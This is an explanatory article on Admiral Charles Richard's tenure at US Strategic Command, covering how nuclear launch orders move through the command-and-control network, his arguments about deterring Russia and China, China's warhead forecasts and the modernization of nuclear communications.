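# Admiral Charles Richard on Nuclear Command and Control and AI Decision Support

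## Who Charles Richard is and how a US nuclear order works

Charles Richard is a retired US Navy admiral. From November 2019 to December 2022, he led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces and plans their use. Since March 2026 he has been president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organization in Virginia that works for the Pentagon. His public statements are mostly about deterring Russia and China at the same time, rebuilding the network that carries a president's nuclear orders, and using AI to inform nuclear decisions.

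Richard earned a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Alabama and then served more than 40 years in the Navy as a submariner. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was one of the last officers on active duty to have interviewed to join the Navy's nuclear propulsion program with its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover (*Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Charles A. Richard*, 2019). ExecutiveGov's *Vice Adm. Charles Richard Confirmed as Stratcom Chief* lists the submarines USS Parche and NR-1 among his early commands. He later ran STRATCOM's global strike component, served as STRATCOM's deputy commander from September 2016 to June 2018, and then commanded the Navy's submarine forces. On 18 November 2019 he took over STRATCOM at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, his third posting there as an admiral, according to the Department of Defense's *Admiral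 Takes Helm at Stratcom* (2019).

Richard's official IDA biography, *Adm. Charles A. Richard, USN (Ret.)*, says he oversaw more than 150,000 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on STRATCOM puts the command's staff at 41,000. The larger number probably includes everyone in the armed services who works on the nuclear mission, which is how the deputy defense secretary used it at the 2019 ceremony. According to the same primer, Admiral Richard Correll, whose name is easy to confuse with Charles Richard's, has led the command since December 2025. General Anthony Cotton of the Air Force served between the two.

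Richard retired in January 2023 and became a professor at the University of Virginia's Miller Center. IDA (2025) announced in October of that year that its trustees had chosen him as president. The institute employs more than 1,000 scientists, technologists and analysts and runs three federally funded research and development centers, private bodies that do long-term analysis for government agencies. IDA's *Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division* (2026) mentions studies of how the Pentagon tests its weapons and help introducing the department's testing manuals. Other work is closer to Richard's own subjects. In 2023, well before he arrived, a congressional commission on nuclear strategy issued its report through IDA and judged existing modernization plans "necessary, but not sufficient" for a world with two nuclear peers.

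The department whose nuclear programs Richard defended before Congress is now a major customer of the organization he runs. He speaks about those programs today with an insider's knowledge, but also with a professional interest in the department's goodwill. That interest cannot explain what he said while in uniform, though advocacy was part of that job too. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired his confirmation hearing, told him he would be "the most prominent advocate" for what the nuclear forces required.

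### What STRATCOM's commander decides

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of Congress or any military officer, and neither can overrule the order. General John Hyten, Richard's predecessor, told senators that the commander's job was to give advice and that the president had the authority to launch.

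Richard described the post similarly in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for VADM Charles Richard, U.S. Navy* (2019). He said he would be "a committed advisor to our nation's leaders" and would carry out lawful orders. He wrote that any recommendation to use nuclear weapons would have to respect the law of armed conflict and would come only in an extreme situation, when vital American or allied interests needed defending. That law requires a strike to be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, do harm in proportion to its military purpose and avoid needless suffering.

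The commander has no vote on whether to use a nuclear weapon, but has more influence earlier, through planning. *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), describes the process. Each president keeps or replaces a classified document that sets out what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers review the work throughout. The commander's staff at STRATCOM keep the finished options, from which a president would choose, up to date. For example, if Russia dismantles missile silos under a treaty, planners take those silos off the target list.

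STRATCOM also sets requirements for nuclear forces and, since 2018, has led the effort to modernize their communications, though the armed services buy the equipment.

### The forces and the network that connects them

The US nuclear triad consists of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Crews can launch Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within minutes, but the missiles sit in fixed silos whose locations an enemy knows. Ohio-class submarines carry Trident II missiles at sea and have a good chance of surviving an attack on US territory. B-52 and B-2 bombers carry cruise missiles or gravity bombs and can leave their bases early in a crisis, before the president has decided on a strike.

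Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, networks and procedures that warn the president and carry nuclear orders to these forces. By some estimates it has about 250 separate parts. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe its standard as "always/never", meaning that a president's order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, since every lock that stops an unauthorized launch could also obstruct an authorized one.

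### From warning to launch

| Step | Part of NC3 that serves it | What software and people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites, then ground radars | Software processes sensor data and informs people |
| Assessment | Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system | Software combines and displays the data; commanders judge whether an attack is real |
| Conference | National Military Command Center and secure links | Officers and officials advise the president |
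| Choice of option | The "football" and its book of strike options | The president decides |
| Authentication | The "biscuit," a code card | Officers confirm the president's identity |
| Transmission | Command centers, relay aircraft, satellites, land lines | Officers encode and send the order |
| Execution | Launch control centers, submarines, bombers | Crews verify the order and carry it out |

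If a country fires ballistic missiles at the United States, satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organization in Colorado; STRATCOM's Global Operations Center in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts detect the missiles later. For an ICBM, Knight-Boyle estimates that this happens roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

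The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in a heat detector is unlikely to cause one in a radar as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 gives the official name for comparing them, "dual phenomenology." According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, automated displays show the events and officers confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. NORAD's commander then judges whether North America is under attack, while STRATCOM's commander validates missile warnings for other regions. At this stage people are judging a matter of fact, largely from what the software shows them. When the new Space Command took over the sensors in 2019, STRATCOM kept the duty of certifying the warning system, which Richard promised senators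 he would do every year.

Advisers join a call in rising order of seniority until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, STRATCOM's commander or the officer in charge at the Pentagon center would probably bring the president in immediately. The call begins as an emergency conference about what is happening. It becomes a formal decision conference once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, which STRATCOM's commander would likely present. Any of these advisers might be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore the advice of those who join.

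A military aide stays near the president with the "football," a briefcase that holds communications equipment and the "black book" of prepared strikes. President Jimmy Carter found the original book too dense for a fast decision, so officials shortened it. A former aide to President Clinton compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu." The president can pick a strike from the book, wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new option. This choice is the only point in the sequence at which a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Planners can design a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, including a hurried legal review, but a crisis would leave no time to design one that needed hundreds.

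The president then reads a code from the biscuit. The code only proves that the speaker is the president, though people often mistake it for a launch code. The Pentagon center converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it could take a minute. If an attack has destroyed the command centers on the ground, the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can take over as a flying command center. The smaller E-6B can relay orders to all three forces and launch Minuteman missiles itself. The messages travel by hardened satellite, radio, telephone line and undersea cable. The Department of Defense expects some of these links to work through nuclear explosions and others to drop out for minutes or hours.

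Crews open safes and compare the codes in the message with codes on sealed cards. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews of two officers, who turn their keys together at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. The missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine needs about fifteen minutes, and reportedly four people on board have to take part. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

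### Launch on warning, and orders without a warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. The Congressional Research Service calls this launch under attack. The option dates from the Cold War, when planners wanted the Soviet Union to believe that even a huge surprise strike could not prevent retaliation. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, conferencing and the crews' work would leave a president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. A president might order a launch before radars confirm what the satellites detected.

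Nothing obliges a president to launch land-based missiles before an incoming attack hits them. Submarines would probably survive to retaliate later, and bombers could already be in the air. Critics and defenders disagree about whether having the option pushes a president toward using it. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think it does, because missiles still in their silos would be lost. Other critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Defenders answer that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

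That answer is less convincing during a confrontation with Russia or China, when an attack would look plausible. Richard's position in 2019 was closer to the defenders'. He opposed taking ICBMs off alert because an enemy can't be confident of disarming the United States in a first strike if the missiles are ready to fire, and because racing to put them back on alert during a crisis would be dangerous. High alert makes launch on warning possible but does not require it.

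The time pressure disappears if the president starts the conversation with no attack under way. The order would go through the same centers and use the same codes, but officers could stop to ask questions. General Robert Kehler, who commanded STRATCOM before Hyten and Richard, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Without a clear reason, he said, the officer receiving the order should ask for more information rather than refuse outright.

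Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Any check rests with a few senior people, including STRATCOM's commander, because an underground launch crew can confirm that an order is authentic but cannot know why the president gave it. Kehler thought it theoretically possible but implausible that those senior officers would pass on an illegal order.

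## Why Richard said deterrence was weakening

### The deterrence equation

In January 2021, a reporter asked Richard what the incoming Biden administration should consider if it reviewed nuclear strategy. In his answer, recorded in U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021), Richard described deterrence as an equation. He said that when an opponent wants something, the United States can try to keep the opponent from getting it or threaten harm that outweighs its value. If either works, the opponent chooses restraint.

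Richard used no symbols, but the idea fits on one line. Suppose an opponent thinks an attack has a probability *p* of achieving an aim worth *B*, at a cost *C*, and that holding back would leave it with an outcome worth *R*. Deterrence holds while

*pB − C < R*

Missile defenses lower *p*, and the threat of retaliation raises *C*. All four numbers are the opponent's own estimates, so a weapon deters only if it changes what leaders in Moscow or Beijing expect. *R* corresponds to what Richard called "the benefit of restraint." Restraint is comfortable in peacetime but looks terrible to a leader who is losing a conventional war and expects to lose power as well. Much of what Richard warned about is this case, in which the inequality can flip even though no American weapon has changed.

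He also said that deterrence cannot be divided into nuclear, cyber and space parts, because if it fails at any point, it fails as a whole. He therefore wanted one broad strategic review instead of separate reviews of nuclear posture, missile defense, space and cyber.

This theory wasn't new, as Cold War strategists had separated denial from punishment by about 1960. The equation also comes without data, because nobody can measure *p* or *R* as Xi Jinping sees them. People can use it to organize an argument that deterrence is weakening, but not to show that it is.

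### Two rivals at once

Richard told the same reporters that the country had never faced two nuclear peers "who have to be deterred differently." Vladimir Putin and Xi have different goals and make decisions differently, so the same American force might deter one but not the other. American efforts to deter one also affect the other. For example, if the United States deployed more warheads to target new Chinese missile silos, Russian planners would have to assume that those warheads could hit Russia.

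During the Cold War, planners could treat China as a "lesser included case", because whatever deterred Moscow would be more than enough to deter Beijing. Richard said this no longer worked. In remarks that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command published in 2021, he called China "additive to what it takes to deter Russia." He also could not deter them one at a time, because forces committed to a war with one would be unavailable to deter the other.

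How much China's new missile silos add to US requirements depends on what the weapons are for. If deterrence requires the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, every new silo is another target, and the United States needs more warheads. If it only requires the certain ability to destroy what the opponent's leaders value, submarines that survive an attack might be enough for both countries. In public, Richard mostly assumed the more demanding standard without arguing for it.

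He also used the word "peer" inconsistently. In early 2021 he told a reporter that the United States would face two nuclear-capable peers "by the end of this decade." His written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (2022), describes a "three-party nuclear-peer reality" that already exists, then calls Russia and China "near-peers", and later repeats his earlier claim that China would become a strategic nuclear peer if the United States gave up its ICBMs.

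### The *Proceedings* essay

Richard made his fullest argument in *Forging 21st-Century Strategic Deterrence*, an essay he wrote in September 2020 and published the following February in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. The Washington Times (2021) quoted it at length and interviewed him about it.

The first reason Richard gave was that Russia and China had spent years on weapons meant to constrain the United States, test its alliances and "escalate past us." He wrote that Russia had finished about 70 percent of its nuclear modernization and that China's stockpile would double over the next decade, "if not triple or quadruple."

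Richard also argued that after two decades of fighting enemies without nuclear weapons, the US military had come to believe that nuclear use was impossible and not worth its attention. He thought the Pentagon had the opposite problem from the one described by people who accused it of being stuck in the Cold War.

Richard made headlines by warning of "a real possibility" that a regional crisis with Russia or China could quickly turn nuclear if that country's leaders thought a conventional defeat would threaten the regime or the state. This is the case in which *R* collapses. He took little comfort in China's promise, made in the 1960s, never to use nuclear weapons first, because it "could change in the blink of an eye." He also argued that American passivity would increase the danger by convincing both rivals that the United States was unwilling to respond.

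Richard therefore concluded that the military should stop assuming that nuclear use "is not possible" and start assuming that it "is a very real possibility." He wanted the new assumption built into war plans, officer education and weapons buying. STRATCOM had already revised its own assessment, called the *Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure*.

The essay is more cautious than its headlines. Richard wrote that STRATCOM still rated the probability of nuclear use as low. He objected that others were treating low as zero, and that objection is hard to dispute when the event is a nuclear war. The war in Ukraine has since provided a partial test. The War Zone's *Extremely Ominous Warning About China From US Strategic Command Chief* (2022) mentions evidence that Russian military leaders had considered using tactical nuclear weapons there. Russian forces nevertheless retreated from large areas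 in 2022 without using one, so a bad conventional defeat was not enough to cause nuclear use. But those defeats did not clearly threaten Putin's rule, which was Richard's condition for it.

Critics have a stronger case on China. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026), a researcher who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that China has kept its old strategy of sizing its force against whichever country its leaders see as the main threat. The force it built against the Soviet Union could barely reach the United States. After 2011, China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary and concluded that American missile defenses and weapons aimed at Chinese missiles might leave China unable to strike back. On this reading, China is expanding its force to restore a reliable second strike, its old standard, against a more capable opponent.

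China's peacetime storage of warheads also fits poorly with preparing a surprise first strike. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China keeps most of its warheads away from the missiles, in regional depots and a central facility in the Qinling mountains. This only partly answers Richard, because he described a crisis that worsens over days or weeks, which would give China time to bring warheads and missiles together. Kristensen and colleagues also note that Beijing has never defined the "minimum" force it says it maintains.

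### Strategic breakout

Within six months of the essay's publication, commercial satellite images had revealed two large fields of missile silos under construction in western China. In his *Address to the Space and Missile Defense Symposium on China's 'Strategic Breakout'* (2021), delivered in Huntsville, Alabama, on 12 August, Richard said the United States was "witnessing a strategic breakout by China" and that even "breathtaking" might be too weak a word for it. He admitted that no manual or doctrine defined "strategic breakout".

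In September 2021 Richard formally declared China's breakout to the secretary of defense. His March 2022 statement to the Senate defined a breakout as an expansion of military capabilities, in quality and quantity, so rapid that it "enables a shift in strategy" and requires the Pentagon to change its plans or forces immediately. Under that definition, calling China's expansion a breakout means asserting that the Pentagon must respond, though someone could accept that China was expanding very rapidly and still doubt that US forces had to change.

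The March statement was a posture statement, a commander's yearly report to Congress on behalf of the whole command. Its central evidence was China's silos, now in three fields of "approximately 120" each, or about 360 in total. Zhang puts the total at some 320. The statement also cited submarine missiles able to reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, a hypersonic weapon test in July 2021 and signs that China was moving toward launch on warning. It forecast over 700 Chinese warheads by 2027 and said that China probably intended to have at least 1,000 by 2030.

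Richard concluded that China could now carry out "any coercive nuclear strategy." The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that China's nuclear forces were growing rapidly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that in January 2026 China had more land-based ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, but perhaps only 34 warheads deployed with its operational forces. According to the Pentagon report summarized by Breaking Defense (2025), China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos by December 2025, so around two-thirds may still have been empty. A US intelligence assessment disclosed in 2024 also found that corruption had damaged confidence in China's missile force. Chinese crews apparently had to repair some of the silos. In 2022 Richard was describing what China would be able to do once it had completed its buildup.

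Richard's most debatable remark at Huntsville was that "it doesn't matter why" China was building. This is a reasonable view for a commander, since intentions can change much faster than silos, but it is a poor rule for deciding what the United States should build. Zhang expects the size of China's buildup to depend heavily on which missile defenses and counterforce weapons (weapons aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces) Washington buys. In the same speech, Richard praised missile defense because it makes opponents spend more on their missile arsenals. If Zhang is right, that benefit and the growth Richard was warning about are partly the same thing.

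Zhang's account relies on what Chinese leaders and strategists have written about themselves, and it doesn't rule out coercion. A force built to survive an American strike could also make Beijing bolder over Taiwan.

### How the warhead forecasts have held up

Both numbers came from the Pentagon's November 2021 annual report on China's military, although Richard said "over 700" and the report's figure was 700. The estimates changed in later editions, according to Kristensen and colleagues' summary.

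| Pentagon report | Chinese warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Double within a decade |
| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027; 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

Richard's prediction in the *Proceedings* essay has held up well. On the Pentagon's figures, China roughly tripled its stockpile in about four years, rather than the ten he had allowed. The later forecasts look less reliable because production has slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that China had been adding about 100 warheads a year before the slowdown. Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose by only 20 warheads during 2025, from 600 to 620.

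To reach 700 warheads by the end of 2027, China would have to add 40 a year from January 2026. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 76 a year. At its 2025 rate of 20 a year, it would have roughly 660 at the end of 2027 and 720 at the end of 2030. So China could still meet the 2027 forecast if it doubled its 2025 rate, but to meet the 2030 forecast it would have to return to something near its earlier pace. It probably has the material to do so. Kristensen and colleagues judge that its existing plutonium and highly enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and that it would need new production to go far beyond that.

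The Pentagon still says China is on track for 1,000. Mark Schneider, a hawkish analyst, finds this hard to square with slower production. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the report as giving a figure "through 2024" and complains that it offered no new count for 2025. (Kristensen and colleagues quote the same sentence as "through 2025.")

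The outside estimates are less independent than they look. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda produced both the SIPRI yearbook's figure and the one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so the two don't corroborate each other. They also can't reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 from the forces they can see, unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They adopted about 620 on the understanding that many of those warheads are for missiles China has not finished fielding, so if the Pentagon's total is too high, theirs probably is too.

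American forecasts of China's warhead numbers have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon counted in 2020.

Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the US stockpile of around 3,700. Richard objected to such comparisons in Huntsville, calling stockpile size a "crude measure" that ignores accuracy, range, readiness and training. He added that treaty limits made two-thirds of American warheads unavailable to him. New START, which set those limits, expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. The legal barrier is gone, but moving warheads out of storage and onto missiles and bombers would still take time.

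### "The ship is slowly sinking"

In November 2022, a month before he left STRATCOM, Richard spoke to the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their suppliers. He said the war in Ukraine was "just the warmup" and "the big one is coming." He then said of deterrence against China that "the ship is slowly sinking."

Richard said deterrence was weakening because China was "putting capability in the field faster than we are", according to the Pentagon news story *Stratcom Commander Says US Should Look To 1950s To Regain Competitive Edge* (Lopez, 2022). He warned that if those trends continued, good plans and good commanders would not make up for having too few weapons. He cited no figures for how fast either country was fielding new equipment.

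To strengthen deterrence, Richard wanted Pentagon officials to stop planning around expected delays to the Columbia submarine, the B-21 bomber and the Long Range Standoff cruise missile. He wanted them to ask what it would take to deliver these programs on time, whether money, people, legal authority or more tolerance of risk. His model was the Hound Dog, a nuclear cruise missile that the Air Force took from a rough idea to two equipped B-52 squadrons in 33 months around 1960. He also called for more submarine construction and faster repairs, because submarines might be the last real asymmetric advantage the United States had.

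He had a point about speed. At the same symposium, an admiral in charge of attack submarines said 18 of the Navy's 50 boats were in maintenance or waiting for it, when only 10 should have been, according to Breaking Defense's *As AUKUS looms, US Navy sub leaders sound alarms at home* (2022). The delays have since grown. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost projection, and that the first Columbia-class submarine will be about 17 months late. China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States, according to a consultancy's study covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

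The same delays have weakened one of Richard's own claims. In January 2021 he told reporters "you cannot life extend Minuteman III", then softened this to say that extending the missile's life was not cost-effective and would soon be impossible. The Air Force now has to keep it in service until at least 2050.

But comparing fielding rates ignores where each country started. China is building up from a few hundred warheads, while the United States is replacing a large arsenal that still works. A new submarine that replaces an old one adds little to the American total, even if it is much better. Fielding rates also don't measure whether crews can use what they receive. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a book-length study, examines whether China's military is prepared to fight. Russia, the other nuclear peer, has delivery problems too, and its Sarmat ICBM is more than eight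 years behind schedule.

Under Richard's equation, deterrence fails when an opponent expects to gain more by attacking than by holding back. If Chinese leaders fear retaliation from submarines they can't find, China could field missiles faster for years without its leaders coming any closer to that belief. To show that deterrence was weakening, Richard needed evidence that their expectations had changed, and the speech as reported contains none. The War Zone raised the possibility of a budget motive but saw no sign that it was the main one. The speech reads as if Richard was frustrated after three years of asking for programs to arrive on time.

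### The sea-launched cruise missile

Richard also argued for the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N), which put him at odds with the Biden administration, under which he was serving. The Trump administration had proposed the missile in 2018, together with the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for Trident missiles. The Navy deployed the W76-2 within about two years, but the cruise missile was a longer project, and the Biden administration dropped it from its budget request in the spring of 2022.

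Richard then wrote to Congress that Russia's war in Ukraine and China's nuclear growth had convinced him there was a gap in deterrence and in the reassurance of allies. He wanted a low-yield weapon that was not a ballistic missile and could be made available without visible preparations. The W76-2 does not meet these requirements because it flies on a Trident ballistic missile, and an opponent who detects a Trident launch may fear that a much larger attack has begun. Bombers can carry smaller weapons, but readying them takes time and can be seen by others. A cruise missile on an attack submarine could already be nearby and undetected.

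This reasoning follows from the escalation scenario in his essay. His March 2022 statement said Russia had 1,000 to 2,000 nuclear weapons outside New START, many of them for regional war; seven months earlier he had said over 2,000. If Russia used one to avoid a conventional defeat, it might bet that an American president would not respond with a large strategic strike. A smaller option makes a response more believable, which raises *C*. In Huntsville, Richard drew the same lesson from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Kennedy's wider range of options let him take risks in small steps while Khrushchev's choices were closer to all or nothing. His account omits Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which also helped end the crisis.

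The administration's *Nuclear Posture Review*, published in October 2022, gave three reasons for canceling the new missile: the W76-2 already helped deter limited nuclear use, the missile might not give the United States leverage to negotiate limits on Russia's shorter-range weapons, and the money was needed for other programs. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told Congress that the small added capability did not justify the cost. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Richard and said a president should have several options.

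Critics outside government worried more that a country under fire could not tell whether an incoming cruise missile was nuclear, since attack submarines also carry conventional ones. Richard's own views on escalation lend this some support. In 2021 he said that the United States should be "far more humble about our ability to control escalation in a crisis," and a weapon for limited nuclear war is less useful if the president cannot keep the war limited.

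Later evidence is mixed. The Pentagon's 2025 report, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), says that China is developing warheads below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited strikes on military targets. That strengthens the argument that both Russia and China will have such options. In his 2022 statement, Richard also expected Russia's stock of shorter-range weapons to grow, but the State Department reported in March 2026 that it saw no sign yet of a large-scale increase.

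Congress settled the budget dispute in Richard's favor. It continued the missile program with a small amount of money for 2023, and a year later ordered the Pentagon to make the missile operational by 2034. A 2025 budget law added $2 billion. The second Trump administration supports the missile, and Kristensen and Korda now list it among the weapons in development and production.

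## Rebuilding nuclear command, control and communications

In the January 2021 interview that U.S. Strategic Command published, Richard told reporters that NC3 mattered as much to deterrence as the weapons did and needed replacing just as much. According to General Hyten, his predecessor, parts of the network dated from the 1960s and had already gone through several life extensions. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Hyten as saying that the Minuteman III missile itself was "the easiest part of the structure" to replace, compared with the infrastructure around it.

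### An aging network of 204 systems

Richard said NC3 consisted of "over 204 individual systems." Other counts differ because no fixed rule defines where one system ends and the next begins. Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM Head Tells Hill He's 'Confident' In NC3 Cybersecurity* (2021) gives 62, but that covers only the satellites, submarines, aircraft and other systems whose radios and terminals the Pentagon planned to upgrade.

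How much the systems depend on each other matters more than their exact number. A bomber with a new satellite terminal gains little if the command post can't use the same signal. The Air Force, the Navy and several defense agencies buy the equipment separately, so one late program can hold back others that are on time.

Richard made his case to Congress in three yearly posture statements, growing more specific and more worried over time. In February 2020, he told senators that the network was still "reliable and effective." Its designers had worried mostly about Soviet ballistic missiles and bombers, but it now also had to survive cruise missiles and attacks on satellites and computers. Much of what he described was organizational. STRATCOM had just won approval for a formal description of what the next network must do, and he wanted money and staff to model and monitor the whole enterprise,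 which suggests that the command could not yet do so.

In his April 2021 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Richard set out a plan that divided the work into programs that already had funding, experiments with new technology, revised policies and procedures, and "enablers" such as AI and digital modeling. The plan also defined the first round of new equipment.

In his March 2022 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Richard reported that some of this equipment was in service. He said the old systems still gave the forces sufficient communications, but warned that "sustainment issues increasingly compromise the reliability" of the network and that old age and underinvestment had left "no operational margin."

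Richard used that last phrase to describe the entire nuclear deterrent and its supporting infrastructure, including missiles, submarines and warhead factories, so it isn't evidence that the communications network was close to failing. The statement gave no outage rates or repair times, so nobody outside the government can tell how much of the change in language between 2020 and 2022 reflected deteriorating equipment. In January 2021, Richard said he had "complete confidence" in the network and that the pandemic had tested its ability to operate from scattered sites.

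### The Enterprise Center

In October 2018, the secretary of defense made STRATCOM's commander responsible for operations, requirements and systems engineering across NC3. Until then, these duties had been spread across the Pentagon. STRATCOM set up the NC3 Enterprise Center the following year to do the work. The center answers to the commander but is separate from the rest of STRATCOM.

Richard told reporters to think of the center as "the conductor of a big orchestra." It made sure that everyone who built or operated part of NC3 was working from the same plan, though it wasn't a military service and didn't run a weapons program itself. Rear Admiral Ronald Fritzemeier, who directed the center at the time, said its purpose was to prevent gaps and mismatches as the services modernized their equipment at different speeds. He had set up a board to agree on common technical standards. The secretary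 of defense also issued guidance on which NC3 investments the services were to make, and an operations order set uniform performance standards.

The center's main weakness is that, like a conductor who doesn't pay the musicians, it doesn't buy the equipment. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment oversees NC3 spending and purchasing, while the services run the individual programs.

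Correll said in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate in October 2025, that when STRATCOM and a service disagree about a system, they first try to reach consensus. If that fails, the commander can take the dispute to a Pentagon council on leadership communications and ultimately to the deputy secretary of defense, who decides. Correll said the center's leaders had been able to reach consensus on particular systems. He opposed giving the center even limited power to buy equipment, but wanted it to have more say over which new technologies the department tries out.

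Hays (2026), a former Pentagon space policy adviser, is less satisfied with this arrangement and concludes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organizations. The 2018 decision gave one commander the job of saying what NC3 needs but not control of the money, so "one commander in charge" overstates the change.

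### Why new NC3 "is not a thing"

Richard said that reporters would one day stand on a pier and admire the first Columbia submarine, which the Navy would then operate for 42 years. Nobody would ever admire NC3 Next Generation, the replacement network, in that way, he said, because "it's not a thing." STRATCOM planned to improve the network in increments, each shaped by experiments run during the previous one. This would allow much faster updates than a submarine or bomber gets.

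Replacing the network in increments makes sense because it can't be switched off, but this approach also makes the program hard to hold to account. Everyone will know if the first Columbia-class submarine is late, but a program without a final product has no obvious deadline, and planners can move a delayed feature from one increment to the next.

Increment 1 was also less new than its name suggests. The 2021 statement defined it as "currently funded programs of record," meaning projects already in the Pentagon's budget. STRATCOM had grouped them together and given them common goals. By March 2022, the main parts were at different stages:

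- **Satellite terminals.** The services had begun fielding the Family of Advanced Beyond Line of Sight Terminals, which replace antiquated equipment at command posts and on aircraft. They connect to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry the president's voice conferences and orders to the nuclear forces.
- **Encryption.** The National Security Agency and the services had started replacing outdated devices that scramble messages.
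- **Older ground networks.** The Air Force was replacing the telephone technology behind the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, one of the older networks for nuclear messages. Engineers were also converting other land lines from analog to digital, as a first step toward a standard ground network for all of NC3.
- **Reconfigurable links.** Richard wanted to be able to rearrange the network while using it, presumably so that messages could take another route if an attack destroyed part of it. He said the details were too sensitive to discuss.

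The 2021 statement also called for low-frequency radio with longer range, better protection and faster transmission. Very low frequency signals can reach submerged submarines, though they carry little data. In 2022 STRATCOM reported a first demonstration of digital high-frequency radio and a mobile communications kit that could serve as a backup for directing forces.

The increments were also supposed to free the network from the constraints of older equipment. Richard complained that new equipment still had to work in older modes so that it could communicate with equipment nobody had replaced. The network has to keep those modes, and any weaknesses in them, until the last old terminal is gone.

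### Cyber security and the value of isolation

In late 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which many federal agencies used. In the January 2021 interview, a reporter asked Richard whether any part of his command used it too.

Richard replied that NC3 "operates in relative isolation" and didn't face the same threats as the wider government. He had seen no sign of a compromise, and his staff ran and tested the systems constantly. He never said directly whether any of them used SolarWinds software. He did say that STRATCOM had taken "a handful of actions on a handful of systems" on orders from Cyber Command and the headquarters that defends the Pentagon's networks. These may only have been precautions, but they show that NC3's isolation was partial, because some guidance written for the Pentagon's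 ordinary networks also applied to it.

Three months later, Richard gave senators similar reasons for confidence. He said the network had "tremendous redundancy" and received the best intelligence, according to Breaking Defense. He also told them that modernization was the "number one thing" he needed to feel as confident in the future. If someone extended the life of a weapon built before the internet and then asked him why it wasn't secure, he said, his answer would be "I don't know how."

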